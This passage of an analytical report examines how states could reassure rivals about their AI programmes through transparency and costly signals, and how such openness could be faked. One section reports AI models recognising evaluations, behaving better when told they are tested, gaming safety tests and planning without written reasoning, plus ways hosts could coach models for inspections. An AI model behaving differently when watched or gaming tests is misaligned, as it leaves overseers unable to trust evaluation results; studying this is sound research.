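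Even a low percentage is better evidence of a state's present conduct than of its character. In this example, the state with the highest cost of defecting would still defect if a full-strength plan were sure to succeed, since it would get 0 by defecting and −0.2 by staying peaceful. The receiver therefore learns only that the sender is probably not plotting while plots are hard to hide, not that it is benign.

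### Why a hostile state might welcome some transparency

In the model, added transparency can help hostile states when the cost of containment is low. With a containment cost of 0.05 and transparency at 0, the receiver contains every state, whatever it sees. Twenty states in 100 defect anyway, because staying peaceful would cost them even more. The receiver fails to notice half of them, so 10 of the 90 states that look peaceful, or 11%, are plotting. Relaxing toward a state that looks peaceful would cost the receiver 0.056 on average, slightly more than containing it, so the receiver contains them all and the plotters gain nothing.

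If transparency rises to 0.6, only 8% of the states that look peaceful are plotting. The receiver now loses about 0.04 by relaxing, so it relaxes whenever it sees nothing wrong. A plot has only a one in five chance of going unnoticed, but an unnoticed plot now succeeds, so the average gain from plotting rises from zero to 0.1. This raises the number of states that defect from 20 to 30.

With these numbers, the plotters do best at a transparency of about 0.53, the lowest level at which the receiver always relaxes after seeing nothing. Above that level, more transparency hurts them again, and their expected gain falls from 0.12 to 0.025 at a transparency of 0.9.

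Yoder and Spaniel treat transparency as a fixed feature of a country. If a hostile government could choose its level of transparency, it would want just enough to make its rival relax, so becoming more transparent does not necessarily prove benign intent. Being far more transparent than that would be better evidence, because it would remove most of the benefit of a secret plan. The rival also has a reason not to announce exactly how much openness would satisfy it, since a hostile government could then provide only that much.

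### How to stage an AI opening

The simplest way to fake openness is to show one system and hide another. A government could let foreign testers spend a month with a commercial chatbot while a separate team trains a model to break into the testers' country's military networks. Nobody has to lie to the testers, and their report on the chatbot may be accurate. Soviet officials sometimes managed foreign visitors similarly, by choosing where they went. The report should reassure the rival only to the extent that the rival believes the government has nothing more dangerous.

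A host can also show the right model and change it later, for instance by undoing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The testers could take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and use it to recognise the same file on their next visit. But the host could keep the approved file for visitors and run a different one the rest of the time. Patell and Guest also note that AI systems help to develop their successors. A model that was harmless when tested, and that nobody has altered since, might still help to build a dangerous one.

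A state that expects inspectors on Monday can move its secret model to another site over the weekend, but it can't easily move tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors would therefore learn more from checking what each machine had been doing for the past month than from looking at the files on it. Short notice would also help, but a state that opens up voluntarily sets the terms of the visit and may insist on a long warning.

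Openness can also conceal a project by explaining away its traces. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) define a cover story as a public act that makes an audience less likely to suspect a separate, secret one. Their main case is Guatemala in 1954, where the CIA worked covertly to remove President Jacobo Arbenz while the Eisenhower administration took public measures against him. They argue that the administration must have taken some of these measures for reasons other than their effect on Arbenz, and that the measures gave observers another explanation for his fall.

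This reasoning comes from work that does not discuss AI, but it also applies to AI. For example, a rival might see a sudden jump in a country's chip imports. If it thinks that 20% of countries have a secret military AI project, and that imports jump in 80% of countries with one and 10% of those without, it should put the chance that this country has a secret project at 67%.

Suppose the country also has a large civilian AI programme that it shows to foreign visitors. Imports would jump 70% of the time with the programme alone, and 94% of the time with both the programme and a secret project. A rival that sees the jump should then put the chance of a secret project at only 25%, because the programme gives the imports an innocent explanation. This holds even if countries with and without secret projects are equally likely to run such a programme.

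Visitors could test that explanation by counting the chips. If the country had imported 500,000 and the civilian programme used 300,000, the rival would want to know where the rest were. A hostile host would prefer to show visitors the programme's medical research and keep them away from the accounts. Joseph and Malis find that governments need cover stories mainly when transparency is low. When transparency is high, governments are less likely to risk covert action, and observers are less likely to suspect it.

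### Models that recognise a test

Testers who get the right model may still see unusual behaviour, because some models can tell they are being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, was published on 2 December by the UK AI Security Institute, which checks new models before release. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test.

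Chinese models have also learned to recognise tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that they had gone from almost never doing so to nearly matching American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. American testers in Beijing would therefore face much the same problem as Chinese testers in San Francisco.

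Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

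*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, describes a smaller experiment whose result fits this pattern. peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice began the instructions with a statement that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That statement revealed both that there was a test and roughly what it measured. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and compared the two versions in a single setting, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

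When a state lets a rival's testers examine its AI model, it is likely to know what they are looking for, because the two governments will have discussed it beforehand. A hostile host could pass this on to the model in hidden instructions, or train it to behave well on exactly those questions. The testers would do better to conceal their purpose and mix the questions they care about with many they don't. Records of the model in use would be the best evidence, but a host would be very unlikely to hand over the records of a military system.

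Reading a model's written reasoning may not solve the problem either. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Testers who relied on the written reasoning could miss much of the model's planning.

A good test result is stronger evidence of benign intent if hostile states' models would often fail the test. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is benign, and 95% of models from benign states pass. If 60% of models from hostile states would fail, a pass should raise the rival's estimate to 50%. If most of those models recognised that they were being tested and only 15% would fail, a pass should raise it only to 32%.

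Test recognition can hurt honest hosts too. A benign government might sincerely present a model that behaves well for the testers but breaks into a foreign network on its own a few months later. The rival would probably conclude that the government had tricked it.

### What a rival's own intelligence could catch

A host state can prepare its models and buildings for a visit, but it has less control over what the rival's satellites and spies see the rest of the year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, in four groups, one of which deals with covert projects. The methods assume an international agreement, but a rival could use some of them to check a state that opens up voluntarily.

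Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the images probably won't distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Cooling equipment is the best visual clue. Infrared images might also help, because a data centre whose chips run day and night stays at a nearly constant temperature. Governments could look for buried sites with the methods they already have for detecting underground construction.

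The people and firms that build and run a data centre may reveal more about it than overhead images do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points to researchers, operators, hardware vendors and ventilation technicians, any of whom might talk. Whistleblowers could give a foreign government information that its inspectors would never find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' documents could expose a hidden data centre. It also cautions that inspectors would struggle to find sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden if their owners kept strict security.

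Yoder and Spaniel call this strict security the cost of secrecy. To stop leaks, a hostile government might have to build on a small scale, buy parts through middlemen and turn away good engineers it doesn't trust. Each precaution slows the project. A rival that finds nothing can't rule out a secret data centre, but it can reasonably hope that any such project is smaller and slower than one run in the open.

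Opening up also gives the rival's spies something to check. Suppose satellites have found 40 buildings that look like large data centres, and none of them stands out. If the host then declares 37 of them, the rival knows to look more closely at the other three. They may turn out to be warehouses, but if one is a data centre, the host has made a false statement that its rival can expose.

Intelligence services are weaker at judging ideas than at counting hardware. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises a proposal that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. States would first have to detect those projects, and a count of chips doesn't reveal better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek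 released R1 in January 2025, a model that cost much less to build than leading American ones. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake and take a Chinese stockpile of chips for a race to superintelligence when it was meant for a national cloud computing service.

AI Frontiers also argues that Chinese spies have an easier job than American ones, because American laboratories were poorly secured in 2025 while China's closed system makes Chinese laboratories hard to infiltrate. If so, the United States is more transparent in Yoder and Spaniel's sense, whether or not Washington wants to be. Beijing should then learn more from finding no American plot than Washington learns from finding no Chinese one. Openly released Chinese models narrow the difference a little.

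A hostile state may also fake weakness. AI Frontiers suggests that a government afraid of sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look less advanced. Letting a rival inspect a mediocre model would be a convincing way to do this. The rival might then stop worrying about a decisive advantage without deciding whether the host was benign. Testers should therefore be suspicious when a model performs badly as well as when it behaves well, and compare it with what the host's chips and researchers should be able to produce.

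### Does refusal prove hostility?

Even if a hostile state can fake openness, one might expect a benign state never to refuse it. A well-known argument in economics supports this. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately found that when sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet.

The argument can be applied to a set of states whose AI programmes have danger ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each state wants to look harmless and can prove its true rating without giving anything up. If they all stayed silent, a rival would assume the average rating, 50. Every state rated below 50 would therefore look safer if it proved its rating. Once those states have done so, the average among the silent states rises to 75, and those rated below 75 have the same reason to disclose. This process, known as unravelling,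 continues until only the most dangerous states are silent, so a rival can infer that any state refusing to disclose is among them.

The same reasoning applies to partial openness. A state that shows three of its four data centres has refused to show the fourth, and a rival that knows about the fourth should assume the worst about it.

Unravelling stops early if states have innocent reasons to avoid disclosure, such as protecting commercial secrets or keeping information from enemies elsewhere. Suppose a state loses 1 unit for each point of apparent danger and 30 units by proving its rating. Every state rated above 40 then does better by staying silent. The silent states have an average rating of 70, so a state rated 40 would gain 30 units by looking less dangerous and lose 30 by proving its rating. The table shows the result for different losses from proving a rating.

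| Cost of disclosure | States that stay silent | Average rating of silent states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only those at 100 | 100 |
| 10 | Those above 80 | 90 |
| 30 | Those above 40 | 70 |
| 50 | All | 50 |

If disclosure has a cost of 50, no state discloses, so a refusal is uninformative. If the cost is 30, a refusal is bad news, but the state refusing could be fairly harmless or the most dangerous one.

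Real states also differ in how much they would lose by disclosing, and a rival may not know how much a given state would lose. Suppose half of them would lose nothing and the other half would lose 60. All of the second group would stay silent, and so would the members of the first group rated above 59. Those members have no innocent reason to refuse, but silence makes them look safer than the truth would, because the rival can't distinguish them from states that do have one. The average rating of the silent states would be 59, not much worse than the 50 that the rival would have assumed to begin with.

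The argument also requires that a state be able to prove its rating, and that its rival know that it can. A seller can prove the weight of a bag of flour by letting the buyer weigh it, but no government can yet prove that it has no hidden AI systems. Even a benign government that was willing to show everything might therefore fail to convince its rival, and it may decide that a partial opening would bring all the risks and little of the trust.

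Yoder notes that hostile states benefit when benign states are reluctant to be transparent, because the hostile states' own refusals then look normal. A rival may still mistake an innocent refusal for a sign of guilt, as the United States did with Iraq.

A rival can make a refusal more informative by asking for something less burdensome. In the table, cutting the cost of disclosure from 30 to 10 raises the average rating of the silent states from 70 to 90, because most of the fairly harmless ones now agree to disclose. A government that turns away inspectors who want to read its code may only be protecting its companies. If it also refuses a sealed device that only measures computing, and that it has been free to take apart and examine, far fewer innocent explanations remain.

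## Does the signal hold when AI may shift the balance of power?

Suppose the United States lets China examine its AI systems, the Chinese testers find nothing alarming, and Beijing concludes that Washington means no harm. Five years later, an American company builds a system far ahead of anything in China. Beijing reached its conclusion when the US government had good reason to fear Chinese retaliation, but that government may now have little to fear and may have a different president.

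### Good behaviour by a rising state

A hostile state often behaves well while it is weak, because stronger states would punish it otherwise. Yoder argues that a rising state's cooperation is therefore a poor guide to its later conduct. A rising state also has a reason to hide its aims, since revealing them early could lead rivals to block its growth.

A hostile state might gain 10 units by breaking an agreement today but lose 25 to sanctions. If it keeps the agreement and grows for five years, it might gain 60 by breaking it then, when sanctions would hardly hurt. It will therefore cooperate for five years, just as a benign state would, and a rival watching it throughout will learn little about what it wants.

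American observers had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s. China had shown no significant sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation kept its economy growing and helped it avoid containment. Yoder writes that the United States began to compete with China as a hedge, though it did not go to war over its doubts.

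A rising state's bad behaviour can be misleading too. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several Western Hemisphere issues that mattered far more to Americans than to the British. Those quarrels ended in America's favour because its power was growing, and the two countries then found that they largely agreed on the broader issues Britain cared about. Similarly, China might keep its military AI closed because of Taiwan without having ambitions beyond it.

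With AI, the rising state may already be the strongest one. A state is rising if it is gaining power relative to its rival, so the United States would be rising if its lead in AI were about to become a decisive strategic advantage. Beijing can study decades of American conduct, but the United States faced the threat of nuclear retaliation throughout that period. A decisive advantage would remove that restraint, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems of how the United States would then act.

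### Larger prizes and changing aims

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a signal sent today may not reassure a rival about the future. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gains from a decisive advantage may be so large that whatever the state gave up beforehand looks trivial. A deposit of $100 billion would matter to the United States today, but if AI made the economy ten times larger, losing it would hurt about as much as losing $10 billion would now.

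The type shift problem is that the sender's aims may change after it sends the signal. New leaders may take office, or the current ones may want more as they become able to get more. Nobody in government has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would give them, so a rival can't judge from anyone's record how they would use it.

Patell and Guest work out how much change a rival could tolerate. If trampling would cost the rival V<sub>B</sub> and a preventive war would cost it c, then even a rival that is certain of the sender's good intentions today will hold back only if

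p ≤ c / V<sub>B</sub>

where p is the chance that the sender turns hostile before it gains its advantage. With V<sub>B</sub> at 100 and c at 20, the limit is 20%. Suppose a benign state has a 5% chance of turning hostile each year. If the advantage is four years away, p is 19% and the rival holds back. If it is five years away, p is 23% and the rival attacks.

Uncertainty about timing also makes the signal harder to read. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, argues that a receiver will struggle to judge a signal's cost if it does not know the sender's time horizon. Suppose a decisive advantage would be worth 50 to a hostile state that values a gain 20% less for each year it has to wait. If the state expects the advantage in two years, it values that advantage at 32 today and would accept transparency that cost 15 to protect its chances. If it expects to wait ten years, the advantage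 is worth only about 5 today, and it would refuse. A rival that doesn't know which date the sender expects can't tell whether a hostile state would have made the same sacrifice.

### When a state pays, and what it can get back

CSET took its four kinds of cost from a scheme that Kai Quek set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). The scheme sorts costs by whether the sender pays now or later, and by whether its later conduct changes the amount. Each kind could arise in an AI opening:

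| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example of an AI opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | The president publicly promises a rival's testers access to every new model |
| Sunk | Now | No | The government publishes the weights of its best model |
| Installment | Later | No | The government agrees to host inspectors every year for ten years |
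| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | The government moves AI chips to a neutral country, where the rival can inspect them, and gets them back after ten peaceful years |

Quek had threats in mind. When the United States builds a nuclear base in another country to show that it will defend that country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A government that builds bomb shelters pays a reducible cost, because the shelters reduce its losses if it goes to war. A state that wants to reassure its rival instead needs a cost that it can recover by keeping the peace, and Patell and Guest found few precedents for that.

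Ten years of inspections are an installment cost only if the host admits the inspectors every year. Quek points out that a sender can sometimes stop incurring such costs, in which case it needs some other commitment to make its promise believable. A state that gained a decisive advantage in the fourth year could send the inspectors home and avoid the remaining six years of inspections.

Promises that tie a leader's hands may not last either. Yoder cites James Fearon's argument that long-term commitments do not attach firmly to the leader who made them, because leaders and circumstances change. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with a country, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care about those dealings. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since an American president might prefer leading a rich and admired country to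 ruling a resentful world. But they doubt this would be enough to make the promise credible.

### A hostile state will outbid a benign one

The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper model these arguments as a game, adapted from Fearon's work on threats. A state that is about to gain a decisive advantage first incurs a loss of m. Its rival sees this and either attacks or waits. If there is a war, each side loses c. If the rival waits, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival. Trampling is worth V<sub>D</sub> to a hostile state and nothing to a benign one.

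Suppose m is a sunk cost, such as the secrets a state gives up by publishing a model's weights, and the rival attacks any state that refuses to accept it. A benign state loses m if it accepts and c if it refuses, so it accepts if m ≤ c. A hostile state that accepts avoids the war and can also gain V<sub>D</sub> by dominating its rival later, so it accepts if m ≤ c + V<sub>D</sub>. If c is 20 and V<sub>D</sub> is 50, a benign state would accept a cost of up to 20 and a hostile one up to 70.

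Any sunk cost that deters the hostile state would therefore deter the benign one first. A very large sacrifice might even be a bad sign. If a state gave up secrets worth 40 to avoid an attack, its rival should become more suspicious, because a benign state would have given up no more than 20.

The signal doesn't become informative if hostile states send it only some of the time. In Kydd's game, such partial imitation can still leave the signal with some information when the first-round stakes are too low to deter every hostile state. Here, a benign state would refuse to send the signal whenever a hostile one found it barely worthwhile. Installment costs, which are spread over time, fail for the same reason, since in the model both kinds of state bear them whatever they do with their advantage.

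Tied hands and reducible costs can work because a state can avoid the loss by leaving its rival alone. If trampling the rival would trigger a penalty of 50 or more, even a hostile state would gain nothing by it. The rival could then rely on the penalty without knowing whether the state was hostile.

Tied hands could also reveal the sender's type in one special case, where a hostile state fears losing its lead so much that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty were at least 70, such a state would refuse to tie its hands, and a benign one would agree. But the rival attacks any state that refuses, so identifying a hostile state this way would lead to war.

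The result for sunk costs rests on some strong assumptions. The rival can only attack or do nothing, so a hostile state that refuses to send the signal is certain to face war and has little to lose by imitating a benign one. The model also sets the same sunk cost m for both types, although an inspection that exposed attack plans would hurt a hostile state more.

However, that difference would have to be very large to change the result. With these numbers, an opening would separate the types only if a benign state lost no more than 20 from it and a hostile state lost at least 70, a gap as large as the value of a decisive advantage to the hostile state. In the earlier example of admitting inspectors to every large data centre, the losses were 11 and 18. That gap of 7 could separate the types only if a decisive advantage were worth no more than 7 to a hostile state.

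### How this fits with Kydd's game

Kydd found that benign states can always choose a first step that reveals their intentions, whereas Patell and Guest find that no sunk cost can do so. Both can be right because they describe different kinds of cost. Yoder and Haynes explain that only a hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating in Kydd's game, whereas a pure sunk cost takes no more from a hostile state than from a benign one. The one-sided opening considered earlier failed to separate the two types because it also cost both the same amount, α/3.

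The two models also differ in that both types gain equally from being trusted in Kydd's game, while a hostile state gains more in Patell and Guest's, because a trusting rival gives it time to reach a decisive advantage. Yoder notes that states in Kydd's game need reassurance because whoever moves first has an advantage, and that this differs from a shift in power caused by one state growing faster than another.

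A power shift can enter Kydd's game in two ways. The simpler one is that the stakes of the second round grow for both types. A disclosure of fixed size then has a smaller α, because α measures the stakes of the first round relative to the second. At a prior trust of one third, the types separated when α was between 0.67 and 2. An opening that puts as much at risk as the second round has an α of 1, which is within that range. If AI makes the second round ten times as important, the opening's α falls to 0.1, and hostile states will start to imitate it.

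A larger first step, about 7 to 20 times the size of the original one, would solve the problem in theory, but no such step may be available. If the second round decides whether a country keeps its independence, the first would have to put at least two thirds as much at risk, and no exchange of test results or training records risks nearly that much. Kydd's conclusion depends on states being able to make the first step as large as necessary.

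AI could instead increase only what a hostile state gains by exploiting a trusting rival in the second round. Kydd's standard payoff for this exploitation is 1. If it rises to 2 and prior trust is one third, the smallest first step that a hostile state would refuse rises from 0.67 to 1.67, while the largest that a benign state would risk remains 2. If the payoff rises above 2.33, no first step can separate benign states from hostile ones.

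The two analyses conflict here. Kydd's claim that benign states can always reassure each other holds with his payoffs, but when the gain from betrayal is large enough, it holds only if trust is already at least one half. Above that level, there is still no upper limit on the first step, but the smallest useful first step may be too large for any government to offer.

### Chips held abroad as a forfeit

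Since sunk costs fail in their model, Patell and Guest look for something a state would lose only if it trampled its rival. One idea is to place many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

Chips make better collateral than money. If the United States deposited money for ten years, it could behave well until it got the money back and attack the next day. It could leave chips abroad indefinitely, because it could still use them. The chips may also help make an attack possible, in which case destroying them would weaken the attacker as well as punish it.

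The forfeited deposit would still have to be worth more to a hostile state than overpowering its rival. If overpowering the rival were worth 50 and the deposited chips 20, a hostile government would give up the chips. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A government about to dominate the world seems unlikely to hold back to keep its artefacts, but a growing deposit of chips might keep pace with what it stands to gain.

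A state with overwhelming power might also take its chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at once. Better algorithms could also make the computers that remained at home sufficient to run a decisive attack, in which case losing the chips abroad would not prevent it.

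Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if there were credible evidence of an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked somewhat like this. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a rival that could fake evidence of a first strike could use the switch to turn off American defences just before attacking.

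The authors call all these ideas speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should. A government might reconsider if war looked close, but by then there would be little time to find a host that both sides trusted and ship the chips there.

### Machines that cannot attack

A state could also try to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest discuss Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of active shields, weapons with built-in limits that stop their owner from using them to attack. The most ambitious kind would fire only after an enemy had struck. A simpler kind might be a missile that disables itself if it crosses into the rival's airspace.

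If such limits worked, they would address both the power shift and the type shift. A hostile state could not ignore them however much it stood to gain, and a new president would inherit them along with the weapons. Governments already fit nuclear warheads with devices that prevent unauthorised firing, but those devices restrain individuals, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the whole government that built it.

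The rival would need to confirm that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States was not building other weapons without them. Weapons with these limits would also have to make up much of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest. The limits would have to resist deception too, since an American government might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Deception would be harder if a missile's limits depended only on its location rather than on who started a war.

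It would be harder still to build a general-purpose AI system that could not help with an attack, since developers can't yet reliably make their models refuse dangerous requests. To keep a restricted system from helping to build unrestricted successors, Patell and Guest consider one that would help with AI research only if every later system carried the same restrictions. They warn that this could be dangerous too, because developers need to be able to correct mistakes in an AI system's goals. Someone could also use the method to make harmful goals permanent.

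An imperfect limit can still be useful. If it made the country's own first strike likely to fail but left it able to defend itself, the rival would have less reason to attack first. For now, simple limits on particular weapons look more promising than a guarantee covering every American AI system.

### Reassurance that outlasts a president

Laws may be a more practical answer to the type shift, because they stay in force when leaders change. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another country. The wording would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack carried out by AI, which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

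Congress could also demand to know more about secret weapons. The Pentagon can currently restrict reports on some of its most sensitive programmes to a few members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest propose ending those restrictions for weapons developed with AI. More people could then object to an attack, though a rival might take the change as a sign that such weapons were coming.

A later Congress could repeal these laws, but it would have to do so publicly, which would give a rival some warning. The rival would get much less warning if a president ignored the laws. At best, the laws would then raise the chance that someone inside the government objects in time.

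Repeated openings can also reassure a rival after a change of leadership. Patell and Guest observe that continuing diplomacy renews a state's assurances and provides some evidence that its aims have not changed. The same should be true of inspections. In the earlier example, a benign state has a 5% chance of turning hostile each year, so the risk reaches 23% after five years. If each year's visit showed that the current government was still benign, the rival would face at most a 5% risk that the state had turned hostile since the last visit.

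A patient hostile government would keep opening its AI program to inspection until it no longer needed to. Repeated inspections therefore help much less against such a government than against one whose intentions change later. Inspections also have to be frequent. If a state could turn its lead into a decisive advantage in six months, an annual inspection might come too late to warn anyone.

If the sender opens up early, while the two sides are still roughly equal, its rival can still punish a broken promise, so the sender has reason to keep its word. But its cooperation then reveals less about how it would behave without that pressure. Opening up early also leaves more time for leaders to change before the balance of power shifts.

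Early transparency has a clearer benefit when it stops either side from getting far ahead. Suppose sharing research methods with a rival cuts a state's chance of a decisive advantage from 40% to 10%. A hostile state that values that advantage at 50 loses 15 in expected value by sharing, and one that values it at 500 loses 150. Unlike a fixed deposit, this loss grows with the value of the advantage. A benign state, which does not want to dominate its rival, would give up only some protection against it.

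Even a hostile state might share its methods if refusing meant war, but the sharing would make its rival safer whatever the state intended. It would have to happen before the lead became decisive, because after that the leader could stop sharing and its rival would be powerless to respond. Patell and Guest exclude this way of preserving the balance of power from their strategy of restraint, which concerns a state that already has the means to trample others. Two states only months apart in AI may find it easier to preserve the balance than to make promises about what happens once it is gone.

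### What the rival can do

The receiver can make the sender's cooperation more informative by continuing to protect itself. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, studied limited containment of a rising state, short of war. Such containment reduces the reward for pretending to be benign, because even a state that behaves well has to overcome some opposition as it grows.

Suppose a hostile state that leads in AI could force concessions worth 15 from its rival today, or wait for a decisive advantage worth 50. If the rival relaxes, the state has a 60% chance of gaining that advantage, so waiting is worth 30 and the state behaves well. The rival could instead hedge by continuing to build its own models, strengthening its computer networks and dispersing its nuclear forces. If this cuts the state's chance to 20%, waiting is worth only 10, so the state will demand concessions now and reveal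 its hostility. A benign state would not demand them either way, so good behaviour towards a rival that hedges is better evidence of benign intent than good behaviour towards one that relaxes.

Yoder found that cooperative signals can then be informative enough to prevent preventive war even during large shifts in power. This is much more hopeful than Patell and Guest's conclusion, and much of the difference comes from what the rival can do. In Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* (2025), the rival can respond with anything from inaction to limited harassment to full-scale war, and the rising state chooses how hard to push. Having limited responses available prevents war in that model and lets the rising state show its aims by holding back. Schram and Yoder conclude that mistaken preventive wars should be less common than many scholars have argued.

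Hedging has limits. If a decisive advantage were worth 500 to the hostile state, a 20% chance of it would be worth 100, and the state would keep waiting. The rival would have to cut the chance below 3% to make it act early. Limited measures also harm benign states, and they have to slow the project that matters, which is difficult if a rival can count chips but can't see better algorithms. In a 2026 review of this work, Yoder writes that under large power shifts, signals often can't fully distinguish hostile states from benign ones, and that the remaining doubt leads to wasteful competition short of war.

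A receiver might also test the sender by withdrawing from a region. In *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (2019), Yoder argues that a declining state can learn what a rising state wants this way, by seeing whether the rising state tries to take over. Good behaviour under pressure means little, and withdrawing removes some of the pressure. Yoder finds that withdrawal is most informative when the declining state does it early, while it is still strong.

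To test a rival's intentions in AI, a government might stop competing to supply a third country's computer networks and watch whether the rival took control of them. But a hostile state that expected a decisive advantage within a few years could easily pass up the chance to control one small country. The test would therefore detect impatient hostile states more reliably than patient ones, and the third country would bear much of the risk.

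*The Uncertainty of Decline* tests Yoder's theory of hedging and withdrawal against four historical cases, including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere and its opposition to a rising Germany in the 1890s. The cases largely supported the theory, but the leaders were mostly unaware that either strategy could help them learn about a rival. A government today might likewise hedge only to protect itself, and not notice that it now had better evidence about its rival's intentions.

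### When partial reassurance is enough

A rival is hardest to reassure when it is sure the other state will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that a rival needs less reassurance if it doubts this or expects to catch up before the advantage does it lasting damage.

In their model, a rival that would lose 100 from being trampled and 20 from war attacks only if it puts the risk of being trampled above 20%. That risk is the chance that the sender gains a decisive advantage multiplied by the chance that it would use that advantage to trample others.

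| Chance of a decisive advantage | Largest chance of hostile use at which the rival still waits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | 100% |

If the rival thinks an advantage is certain, the sender has to convince it that hostile use is at most 20% likely. If the rival sees only a 50% chance of an advantage, a modest opening could be enough. For example, if the opening lowers the chance of hostile use from 50% to 35%, the risk of trampling falls from 25% to 17.5%, and the rival waits. If the rival thinks an advantage is at most 20% likely, it has no reason to attack even a state it knows to be hostile.

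The losses expected from war matter as much as trust. Against a nuclear-armed country, c might be closer to 80 than to 20, and the rival would then tolerate a risk of up to 80%. This helps explain why preventive war looks unlikely even though reassurance is difficult. An AI system able to disable nuclear forces would therefore be doubly dangerous, since it would make trampling more likely and might tempt its owner to think a war would now bring few losses.

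The rival's precautions also lower the risk, because networks that are hard to break into and missiles that are hard to find make a decisive advantage less likely. If China still doubts American intentions, these precautions may allow it to wait, even though a benign American government might see them as a poor reward for its openness.

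## How do people respond to costly reassurance in experiments?

Models of reassurance assume that governments work out what each type of rival would do and revise their trust accordingly. Political scientists have tested parts of this assumption on students, voters and a few politicians. In the experiments below, participants played games for money or read about troops, military budgets and threats of war. None of the experiments concerned AI, so the participants' choices are evidence of how people judge costly gestures in general.

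### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game in 18 sessions at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played between 24 and 43 games per session, which gave 8,046 observations. In each game, the experimenters paired players at random and made each one benign or hostile by paying them in dollars according to that type's payoffs. For example, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated in the second round.

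Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes, α, took one of six values from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a prize of 50 cents, and said how sure they were. They could not talk to each other, so they could signal their type only through their moves.

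Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. They wanted an easy test first, because a theory that failed it would be unlikely to explain real governments. The model predicted that benign players would cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that two benign players would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of them. In their preliminary trials, with trust at one third, players cooperated far less than the model predicted, and reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than predicted.

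### Where Kydd's theory held up

Cooperation was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher, as Kydd had predicted. Benign players made under 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes (α = 0.2) and nearly 85% at the highest (α = 2). If about half of all players were benign, they were at most one and a half times as likely as hostile players to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and more than five times as likely at the highest.

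Hostile players faked cooperation much less often as α rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players cooperated at about the same rate up to 0.6 and then became more cautious. Players' stated trust in a partner rose more after the partner made a costlier cooperative move. Benign players were also more likely to keep cooperating after a successful first round when more had been at stake in it.

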